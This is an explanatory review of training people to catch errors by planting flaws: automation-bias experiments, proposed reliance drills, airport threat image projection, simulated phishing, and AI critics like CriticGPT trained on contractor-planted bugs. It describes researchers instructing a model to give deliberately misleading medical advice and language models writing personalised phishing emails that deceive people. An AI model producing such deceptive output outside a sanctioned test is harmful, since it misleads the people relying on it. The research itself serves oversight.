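To teach people when to doubt an automated assistant, a trainer can plant flaws in its advice and let trainees discover that it is sometimes wrong. In several laboratory experiments, people who had seen an assistant fail checked it more carefully afterwards, but only for the kind of failure they had seen.

### Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft

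In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people supervise a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within safe limits. When a part broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. During training, one group saw the aid make some wrong diagnoses. The other group trained with an aid that was always right and was only told that it might fail.

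The simulation hid most readings, such as tank levels and gas flows, until someone clicked on them, which made checking easy to measure. Each fault had certain readings that could confirm it or rule it out. The researchers recorded the share of these readings that a participant opened before ordering the repair, from 0 for no checking to 1 for a complete check.

Participants who had been given wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones significantly more thoroughly, though still not completely. The aid eventually gave everyone a wrong diagnosis, and five of the 24 participants (21%) followed it (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Most of these five had checked little throughout. Five people are too few to show reliably whether the training also prevented mistakes.

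Manzey and colleagues studied this with 88 engineering students, who first learned to diagnose faults without the aid. The researchers warned all of them to check its diagnoses. For half of the students, the aid misdiagnosed the very first fault of the session. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. The number of students who followed that last diagnosis was:

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
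|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single failure therefore seems to have prevented most of the later mistakes. The difference in the totals was statistically significant (p < 0.03), but only narrowly so by an exact test (p ≈ 0.05), which suits such small counts better. Nearly all of the difference came from students who had seen just five correct diagnoses in between. After 20, the two groups did about equally well. These numbers are too small to show that the protection fades, but they provide little assurance that it lasts.

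The students' checking habits lasted at least through the two hours of the longer sessions. Those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) describes the same 88 students, so it is not an independent replication.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without properly weighing other evidence. But the experiment with 88 students suggests that training can at least make the resulting mistakes rarer.

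Trainees probably need to find out that the advice was wrong. In the simulation, a wrong repair leaves the warning light on, so the mistake soon becomes obvious. Radiologists usually get no such signal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Seeing a dozen wrong suggestions evidently did not make these radiologists cautious enough.

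### Missed alarms and wrong advice teach different lessons

An assistant can fail by giving wrong advice or by saying nothing when something is wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether experience with missed alarms also makes people more careful about wrong advice. They analysed data from 23 engineering students using a similar version of the spacecraft simulation. All of them were told that the aid could fail and that they should check the system. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told the students which faults they had detected.

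During the test, the aid missed two more faults. At the first, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the problem in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned from the first missed alarm in the test what the others had learned in training. The main benefit of such training may be that people first see an aid fail where it does no harm, which would matter a lot in a real spacecraft, where they may not get a second chance.

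But the missed alarms did not make students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the reverse pattern in an earlier paper. People who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not look at the system more often when the aid raised no alarm.

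Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function an assistant performs. An AI code reviewer, for example, may report a bug that does not exist or miss a real one. A programmer who has practised only on false reports may learn to check each report but not to look for bugs the reviewer missed.

### Looking without seeing

People can also miss an error after opening all the relevant readings. In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Participants who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no more time than usual.

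In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation right after the final decision and asked the students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what those readings showed. Three remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

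A course that rewards people for completing every step of a check could therefore lead them to check more without paying more attention. Trainers can guard against this by asking trainees what they found as well as whether they checked.

### Teaching people where an assistant is weak

Seeing a few failures may teach people that an assistant is fallible without teaching them when to expect its mistakes. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) mentions an attempt by Mozannar and colleagues to improve collaboration with AI by giving people rules about when they can rely on it. A trainer could illustrate such a rule by showing the assistant's failures in an area where it is weak alongside its successes in areas where it is strong.

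People would gain from knowing where an assistant is weak. Suppose the assistant is right 95% of the time on routine tasks, which make up four-fifths of the work, and 50% of the time on the rest. A person working alone is right 75% of the time on both kinds of task.

| How the person uses the assistant | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always follows it | 86% |
| Always ignores it | 75% |
| Follows it only on routine tasks | 91% |

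Training that made this person distrust the assistant altogether would lower their accuracy by 11 percentage points, while training that taught them where it was weak would raise their accuracy by 5. The spacecraft experiments suggest that people can trust an assistant for one purpose and doubt it for another. But alarms and diagnoses are easy to tell apart, and it may be much harder to recognise the type of question an AI system gets wrong. The weak areas may also change whenever the developer updates the system.

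### Reliance drills

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exposing people to faulty advice during their ordinary work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's output worse and checks whether the user follows it. This resembles simulated phishing, in which companies send their staff fake scam emails.

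The organisation first chooses which errors to plant. They should be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. An investigator can edit the system's answers by hand or instruct the model to mislead the user. For example, Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o Mini to give a false but convincing answer to a question about a patient's heart sounds. The model named the wrong heart condition and invented a plausible explanation.

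The organisation must then weigh realism against safety. An unannounced drill shows how people normally behave, but someone may act on the false advice, so investigators must be able to stop the drill before it does harm. A hospital manager might schedule drills away from emergencies or let doctors suspend them. Hunter and colleagues consider drills for nuclear command acceptable only in a separate training environment.

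Afterwards, investigators correct any harm and debrief the users. The debriefing can turn the test into training, because users learn which advice was wrong and what they should have noticed. It is also meant to keep them from becoming too distrustful or switching to AI tools that their employer does not monitor. Users who fail receive a warning at first. If they keep failing, they might take a course on vigilance techniques such as checklists.

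However, passing a drill does not prove good judgement. In the paper's example, medical students who report every planted mistake pass, even if they also reject all the correct advice.

Failing a drill does not prove over-reliance either. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A student who could not have made the diagnosis unaided needs more medical training, and a warning to be vigilant would help little. To distinguish the two cases, an organisation would need to know how well each person does without the AI. Hunter and colleagues illustrate the drill with hypothetical cases, so its effect on how people check AI advice remains unknown.

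### Noticing an error and acting on it

*EduPanel* planted errors in some of an AI judge's scores, much like a reliance drill without the debriefing. Twelve experts first rated 12 teaching videos on their own. They then saw the AI judge's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong but not that some errors were planted.

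The experts rated their agreement at 2.73 out of 5 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct outputs. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging the output, they caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. This gives a d′ of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts could partly tell errors from correct outputs but were reluctant to object. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

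The experts changed their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. What they noticed may still have affected these decisions, since they had already rated the videos themselves and leaving a rating alone was often a sensible response to a wrong AI score. The changes also differed in direction. Nearly all the revisions after a correct output were improvements, while only 17% of those after a planted error moved towards the planted score.

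The similar rates therefore show that revision rates are a poor measure of whether people act on an error, not that the experts ignored their own doubts. A better test would have the experts approve or block each AI output, because overseers usually have to make that decision at work.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Even people who check an AI's answer may end up more convinced that it is right. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-choice questions each about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants gave their initial view, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

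After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as evidence that it was right, but someone who knows little about surgery can easily miss the relevant fact. Participants' final answers were correct about 74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer from the model.

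Participants in the spacecraft experiments, by contrast, had hours of practice at diagnosing faults without the aid, so once they became suspicious, they knew which readings to check and what those should show. The freelancers had no comparable knowledge of surgery, so experiencing a wrong answer might have made them more suspicious, but it would not have taught them how to check one.

Good overall results can also hide poor oversight. In a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, participants who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages than those who got it wrong (an average of 4.5, against 5.6). Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on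 the rest. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its users can. Trials of failure-exposure training should therefore report results separately for cases where the assistant is wrong.

### Whether people learn to distrust good advice

The main objection to showing people an assistant's failures is that they may then distrust it in general and lose the benefit of its correct advice. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students' trust did fall sharply after one early failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its initial level. But the students did not take significantly longer to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, and they kept checking carefully as their trust recovered. Lower trust therefore does little harm in itself, and some of the drop may be justified.

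Rejecting correct advice would be harmful, but the researchers did not measure how often students did this. Even a small increase would matter when an aid is usually right. In the longer sessions, the aid gave 20 correct diagnoses before the final wrong one. Across the whole experiment, an early failure reduced the share of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis by 16 percentage points. If it also made students reject 0.8% of the correct diagnoses, the total number of errors would not change. The training could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

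Recchia and colleagues measured responses to both right and wrong answers, although they tested forms of assistance rather than training. Half of the 106 freelancers also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. These participants moved towards the model's wrong answers as much as the others did, but moved less towards its right ones. Weak questions may be one reason. Experts reviewed the questions for cases where GPT-4 was wrong, and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

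Showing people arguments for both answers worked somewhat better. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the same paper, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. This group was less inclined to adopt the model's own answer, and was right more often when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly better than the other participants' 69%, and the model alone scored 75%. Their probability estimates were also less accurate.

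These two experiments show that the objection is reasonable, but they don't settle it for failure-exposure training, because neither gave people feedback on when the model had been wrong. In a trial that did, trainees could receive some wrong advice mixed with plenty of correct advice, and learn after each decision whether they should have accepted the advice. The final test would have to count both the wrong advice they followed and the correct advice they rejected.

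## Planted threats at airports and simulated phishing at work

Reliance drills are still mostly a proposal, but airports have planted false threats in real work for more than twenty years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a fake gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener learns right afterwards whether they caught it. Many employers similarly send staff simulated phishing emails. Both programmes test people and are meant to train them through feedback. As early as 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and industrial inspectors work better.

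### How threat image projection works

Airports plant threats using a method called threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the version at one European airport. The system stores about 1,000 X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items, with four views of each object. While a screener inspects cabin bags, the system occasionally chooses a bag and a stored image at random and merges them at a random position. It must also adjust the colour and brightness of the fictional item to suit whatever overlaps it.

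A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button. If the item was fictional, a message immediately reveals this, the item disappears, and the screener inspects the real bag again. If the system had projected nothing, the screener learns that too, and colleagues search the bag or test it for explosives. A screener who fails to respond to a projected item in time receives a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. No message follows when a screener correctly passes an ordinary bag.

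Airports typically project threats onto 1% to 4% of bags. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the rate was 2.9%, and the average screener saw 345 projected threats every six months. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate falls too low need further training, and some airports also reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

Checked-luggage screeners who work out of sight of the bags can't tell whether an image comes from a bag being screened, so the system can show them complete images prepared in advance. Experts can remove unrealistic images beforehand. The set can also include harmless bags, which makes it possible to measure false alarms.

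### Rare threats and scarce feedback

Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will probably never see one at work, and a screener who missed one might not find out for hours, if ever. Projection is meant to address both problems by making threats more common and telling screeners the result each time.

The laboratory evidence for doing this comes largely from Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that in 2007 they tried seven remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets. These included having people search in pairs, forcing them to answer more slowly, and adding other targets that appeared often. The only remedy that raised detection was to interrupt long stretches of rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also raised false alarms.

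Wolfe and colleagues later tested newly trained airport screeners with five sets of bags. Threats were rare in all but the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect of such periods of frequent targets to a lower response criterion that persists after targets become rare again. The screeners had become more suspicious, like the reviewer after Course A in the worked example. Greater suspicion can still be worthwhile at a checkpoint, because a missed bomb does far more harm than an unnecessary bag search.

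Threats are much rarer under projection than they were in these bursts. Most laboratory studies of rare targets use a prevalence of 2% to 5%, so an airport that projects threats onto 2.9% of bags is still in the range where people miss many targets. At that prevalence, a screener who wanted only to minimise total errors would raise an alarm when an image was at least about 33 times as likely to come from a bag with a threat as from one without. At a prevalence of one in a million, the ratio would have to be about a million. Projection should therefore make screeners more willing to raise an alarm, but they may remain quite reluctant.

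Projection gives no feedback on correctly passed bags, which may help because feedback on every item makes people more reluctant to flag. But feedback can also make people flag too often. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which messages that exaggerated how many cancers people had missed led them to flag too many mammograms.

The original problem may also be smaller than laboratory results suggest. In many experiments, participants got feedback after every answer, which screeners without projection would not get. Caruso and colleagues warn that such experiments may exaggerate how much people's criterion shifts in real work.

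### Practice outside the checkpoint

The best evidence that planted threats can improve screeners' skill comes from separate computer courses. X-Ray Tutor, a widely studied training program, places threats in images of bags and tells trainees whether they judged each image correctly. It begins with easy views of the threats, then rotates them, hides them behind other objects and puts them in fuller bags as the trainee improves. The program combines bags and threats on demand, so trainees can't just memorise the images.

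In *Change of search time and non-search time in X-ray baggage screening*, Koller, Drury and Schwaninger (2009) compared 98 screeners who had used X-Ray Tutor for six months with 95 who had not. All worked at the same airport and took a test of 256 images, half of which contained a threat. The trained group detected more threats and raised fewer false alarms. The difference was largest for homemade bombs, which screeners rarely see outside training, and smallest for knives. Hit rates for knives did not differ significantly, so the trained group's advantage with knives came mostly from fewer false alarms.

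The researchers also used response times to estimate what the training had changed. Their model separates the time a person spends scanning an image from the time spent recognising an object, deciding and responding:

share of threats found within t seconds = p × (1 − e^(−(t − n)/s))

Here p is the share of threats the person eventually finds, s is the average scanning time and n is the time for everything else. The groups differed in n for all four types of threat, but in s only for bombs and miscellaneous items such as self-defence sprays. The training therefore seems to have helped people recognise threats more than it changed how they searched. A temporary increase in effort would not easily explain this gain in skill.

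The comparison is weaker because the screeners took no test before the training. Koller and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and experience, but the two groups could have differed in other ways from the start.

X-Ray Tutor has also improved detection of objects outside its own library. At two European airports, 181 screeners practised with it for about 20 minutes a week, while 191 used other training programs. After three months, sensitivity in the X-Ray Tutor groups had risen by 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations for objects in the library and by 0.9 to 1.2 for objects outside it. The comparison groups improved slightly at one airport and not at all at the other.

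This is good evidence that practice transfers, but only to similar objects, because the test's designers chose the new objects to resemble the practised ones. In 2005, Smith and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply when they replaced familiar targets with new images from the same categories. A screener who has practised on one kind of knife may recognise a similar blade but miss one with an unusual shape. Everyone also took the tests on a computer, with a threat in half of the bags, so the results don't show how many more real threats the screeners would have caught at work.

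Practice with safe items may help people detect unfamiliar threats. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes experiments in which some novices learned to recognise only permitted items, while others practised on threats. When both groups were tested on threats that neither had seen, those who had studied permitted items were better at telling dangerous bags from safe ones. They could notice that something did not belong without knowing what it was. Code reviewers might likewise benefit from more practice with sound code, especially if the kinds of bugs they will face are hard to predict.

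Much of this research has a commercial connection. Adrian Schwaninger, a co-author of the study by Koller and colleagues, is affiliated with CASRA, a research centre in Zurich. CASRA released a new version of X-Ray Tutor in 2020, according to its *News & Newsletter*. The connection doesn't make the results wrong, but a trial by researchers with no ties to the product would be useful.

The evidence for projecting threats at airport checkpoints is weaker. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners caught a growing share of projected threats over four years. But the study had no control group, and the airport was required to replace only some of its stored images each year, so screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than double screening.

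### When a projected threat looks out of place

Airport projection provides an unusually direct measure of the artefacts that theory warns about. Because the system places threats at random, a bomb may appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe or lie at an odd angle among neatly packed objects. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from their airport. They judged that 17% showed a threat in an impossible position, 15% showed one badly aligned with its surroundings, and 24% had at least one of these artefacts.

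Another 10% had no artefacts but showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Both problems were much more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray. Screeners found fault with 65% of those images, compared with 8% of the images in which the threat was inside a bag. They reported nothing outside the image that would reveal a projection, such as a delay or a noise from the computer.

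*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) then tested whether the artefacts made threats easier to find. The study used 83 other screeners and the same 600 images, each in one version with the projected threat and one without. Each screener judged about 600 images, a quarter of which contained a threat. Screeners had to click on a threat to report it, so general suspicion alone would not have produced many hits.

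The researchers estimated how several features of an image affected the share of screeners who missed the threat:

| Feature | Change in miss rate, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Stored image of the threat is hard to recognise | +0.50 |
| Other objects cover the threat | +0.30 |
| Threat is badly aligned with its surroundings | −0.16 |
| Threat is in an impossible position | −0.03 (not significant) |

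Badly aligned threats were found about 6.5 percentage points more often, though the confidence interval implies a range of roughly 4 to 9 points. This artefact affected only about one image in six, so removing it would raise the overall miss rate by about 1.1 points, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Impossible positions made no clear difference, perhaps because screeners notice them only after recognising the threat. A screener has to tell a bomb from a shoe before seeing that one passes through the other, and by then has probably recognised the bomb. An object at an odd angle, however, can attract attention before the screener knows what it is. If this explanation is right, the most harmful artefacts in other kinds of work would also be those that stand out at a glance, such as a line of code in a different style from the rest.

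Simple bags distorted the results much more than artefacts did. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded simple bags, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. An attacker would probably choose a full bag in which the weapon is hard to see, so the airport's overall score is higher than its screeners would achieve against a real attacker.

#### Whether screeners hunt for artefacts

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that screeners search mainly for threats, not for signs of projection. They note that difficult views and overlapping objects together had about five times as much influence as poor alignment. They also reason that screeners who relied only on poor alignment would find about one threat in six, but the airport's screeners found 88%.

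The second point rules out only an extreme possibility. A screener could search properly and still look less carefully once nothing seemed out of place. This habit would do little harm with projected threats, since most are easy to find, but it could matter with a real bomb, which would show no projection artefacts. To detect the habit, researchers would have to test screeners on real items after different amounts of exposure to artefacts.

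The estimates also depend on a correlational model. The researchers compared 600 images that already differed in many ways, rather than turning one threat in one bag to different angles, and they assumed which features influenced which others. If badly aligned threats were also easier to see for some reason the model left out, the estimated effect of alignment would be too large.

The model could also understate the effect, because its measure of how hard each stored image was to recognise was how often screeners at the airport had missed that image. Some images may be easy to find partly because they tend to look misaligned in most bags. The measure of difficulty would then include some of the artefact's effect. An experiment that changed only the angle would avoid both problems. The results may also differ with newer machines, which show a bag from several angles or in three dimensions.

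Airports can already reduce the number of artefacts by projecting more threats into reasonably full bags. Only 6% of images with at least medium complexity contained an artefact, compared with 24% overall. Using fuller bags would also make the exercise harder. But Riz à Porta and colleagues advise against leaving out simple bags altogether, and screeners need to check those too.

### What projection scores measure

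A score from projected threats is useful for judging a screener only if it is reliable, meaning that it reflects lasting differences between screeners more than luck. A screener who would find 80% of threats in the long run could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on 100 of them by luck alone.

Buser and colleagues studied this with 1.2 million projections to 728 screeners. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two halves and measured how well the halves agreed across screeners. Agreement increased with the number of images as a standard formula predicts:

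new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In this formula, r is the present reliability and k is how many times longer the test becomes. A reliability of 0.7, for example, rises to 0.82 if the number of images doubles. A common guideline is to require at least 0.7 for comparing groups and at least 0.8, ideally 0.9, for decisions about individuals. The number of projected threats each screener needed to see was:

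| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year, four years later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The test became less reliable as screeners improved, because many scores were close to the maximum and differed little. In the last half-year, 82% of the screeners saw too few threats to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9. An airport that used these scores to send individuals for retraining would often pick the wrong people. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

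Hofer and Schwaninger had found the same problem twenty years earlier. Among 333 cabin-baggage screeners, nearly all of whom scored very high, results from odd and even days correlated at only 0.33 after seven months. Among 74 screeners of checked luggage, who were shown harder, ready-made images, the correlation was 0.70 after a single month.

#### Predicting who will find real items

Projection scores could be reliable and still measure the wrong thing, such as familiarity with the stored images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners found 79% of these items. The odds of finding an item were almost 50% higher for each additional standard deviation in a screener's projection score.

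Scores on projected threats therefore carry over to real objects, at least for ranking screeners. They are less useful for estimating how many real threats a screener will find, because hit rates were higher for projected items than for smuggled ones. The smuggled items were also planted, but they lacked the visual artefacts of projection, and a person had decided where to hide them.

Greater suspicion could also raise a screener's scores on both tests. False alarms would reveal it, but cabin systems do not record them properly. They log an alarm on a bag with a real weapon the same way as one on a harmless bag. Many other alarms concern ordinary breaches of the rules, such as an oversized bottle. Hofer and Schwaninger found that alarms without a projection ranged from 0% of bags for one screener to 19% for another, so differences in suspicion could be large.

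Covert tests could also show whether projection improves detection. An airport could randomly assign screeners different projection rates and compare how many smuggled items each group found. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 79% to 84%, it would need about 940 tests per group. At the rate of testing in the study by Buser and colleagues, that would take more than six years, so several airports would have to take part.

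Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who only ever see fictional threats may come to assume that a bag is safe once they learn that the system projected nothing into it. A code reviewer who found a suspicious line might likewise assume it was correct after learning that it was not a planted bug. Any message saying that a suspected threat or bug was not planted should make clear that the suspicion still needs checking.

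### Simulated phishing

Large randomised trials of simulated phishing have produced much less encouraging results. In the usual exercise, an employee who clicks the link in a fake scam email sees a page that explains the trick and lists the warning signs. Security companies call this embedded training because it takes place during ordinary work.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system, for eight months. They sent ten simulated phishing messages and randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or none. On average, the trained employees fell for the messages only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken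 it long before.

The choice of message affected click rates far more than the training did. Fewer than 2% of employees clicked a link about updating an email password, while about 31% clicked one about a change to the holiday policy. An employer could therefore appear to have made its staff more vigilant by sending messages that were easier to spot later in the year. Trials need a control group that receives the same messages at the same time, as this trial had.

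A small improvement also does little to protect an organisation as a whole, because an attacker may need only one click. If 10% of 19,500 employees would click on a particular message, training that lowered this to 8.3% would prevent about 330 clicks, but more than 1,600 people would still click.

Three-quarters of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it immediately. People who completed an interactive exercise were less likely to be fooled later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Employees who completed several of the non-interactive lessons were more likely to be fooled, but only people who kept clicking on simulated phishing links saw the page again, so this too may reflect who received the lessons.

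An earlier trial found that embedded training could do harm. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) studied more than 14,000 employees of a large company over 15 months. Those who received training after clicking became more likely to fall for later messages. The researchers suspect that the training page gave employees a false sense of security by suggesting that the company was protecting them. Warnings attached to suspicious emails reduced clicks, but they are a form of assistance rather than training.

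A follow-up by Lain and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), helps explain why the lessons achieve so little. When the exercises helped, it was because they regularly reminded employees that phishing exists. The training material added no measurable benefit. Even for the employees who were fooled most often, the main problem was inattention rather than lack of knowledge. The same was true of many of the developers Braz and colleagues tested.

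Clicks on fake messages don't show whether employees became better at telling fraudulent emails from genuine ones. A complete trial would also record how often they ignored or reported legitimate messages, such as a real request from the payroll office.

#### Messages written by language models

Language models can now write convincing practice messages very cheaply. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) had models search for public information about 101 people and write each of them a personal email. Of those who received a fully automated message, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic phishing email.

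These messages could replace standard exercises that staff learn to recognise by their clumsy wording, and they would be closer to real attacks because criminals can use the same models. But the experiment measured how well the messages deceive people, not whether people learn from being deceived. The trials by Ho and colleagues and Lain and colleagues suggest that better messages would not be enough if employees still closed the explanation within seconds.

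### Feedback, frequency and motivation

Airport screeners get far more practice than office workers. The screeners that Buser and colleagues studied saw an average of 345 projected threats in six months, while the hospital employees received ten fake emails in eight months. A screener's criterion could adjust to targets that appear several times a day, but an employee may well have forgotten the last phishing exercise when the next one arrives.

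Screeners also receive fuller feedback. They learn which planted threats they caught, which they missed, and when they raised an alarm although no threat had been planted. In a typical phishing exercise, only employees who click receive a lesson. Those who ignore the message learn nothing, whether they recognised it, were too busy to read it or never saw it. Feedback that comes only after failure can also feel like a punishment, which may be one reason people close the lesson page.

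Airport screeners only look for threats during each turn at the machine, usually about 20 minutes, and a poor score can lead to compulsory retraining. Office workers open emails to get other things done. Checking for fraud slows them down, and an explanation that appears after they click a simulated phishing link interrupts them again.

These differences make it plausible that planted items work better at airports, but the evidence from airports is weaker. Randomised trials of simulated phishing have compared trained employees with untrained ones, whereas no airport study randomly switched projection off for some screeners. The largest gains at airports came from separate courses with many examples and time set aside for practice. An organisation that wants its reviewers to recognise more flaws in AI output would probably do better to copy those courses than to rely on occasional planted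 errors in live work. It could still use planted errors to keep reviewers alert between courses, if it removed each one before anyone acted on it.

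## AI critics trained on planted flaws

AI systems can also practise on planted flaws, and on far more of them than any reviewer or baggage screener will see. Much of this research concerns AI critics, which developers mostly want to use to help people judge AI output. Whether planted flaws make a critic more skilled is a separate question from whether the critic helps the people who use it.

### Help from a critic

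Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) studied the second question in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then asked people to list as many faults as they could find in a summary. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. People working alone found that flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for people who saw the critiques.

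This gain came from people having the critiques in front of them, not from training. Nobody tested whether they found more flaws once the critiques were gone. The critic was trained on human-written critiques, mostly of model-written summaries with natural flaws, and not on planted flaws.

The flaws were planted so that researchers could tell whether people who raise more objections with a critic's help have found more real faults or merely accepted more bad suggestions. Saunders and colleagues had the writer of each misleading summary, who had planted its flaws, judge the objections to it. The writers considered 73% of objections valid when people worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. With critiques, valid objections rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

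The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The critic was better at predicting that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw. This weakness could matter more on harder tasks, because a reviewer who can't find the flaw alone needs the explanation.

### How CriticGPT learned from planted bugs

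Two years later, OpenAI used planted flaws to train a critic. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle errors into programs that ChatGPT had written. In the paper's example, the contractor gives a function called `n_lists` the same bug as the faulty `make_board`.

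The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and checked that it was hard enough to catch by running an existing critic on the altered program three times. If the critic caught the bug every time, the contractor was supposed to plant a subtler one. In the example, the critic flags the name `n_lists` as not very descriptive but misses the bug, so the bug can stay. Keeping the flawed examples that a current detector misses is known as adversarial collection. OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule, but McAleese and colleagues found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated the critic twice during the project.

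Finally, the same contractor ranked their own description of the bug alongside three model-written critiques of the altered program. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict such rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic to write critiques the reward model would rank highly.

For each program it reviews, CriticGPT also generates 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the highest score, which combines the critique's predicted ranking with a bonus for each passage it comments on. Raising the bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more trivial or imaginary ones. The bonus therefore works much like a human reviewer's response criterion, with the advantage that the user can set it directly.

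### What the planted bugs contributed

CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Contractors who compared critiques without knowing who wrote them preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs.

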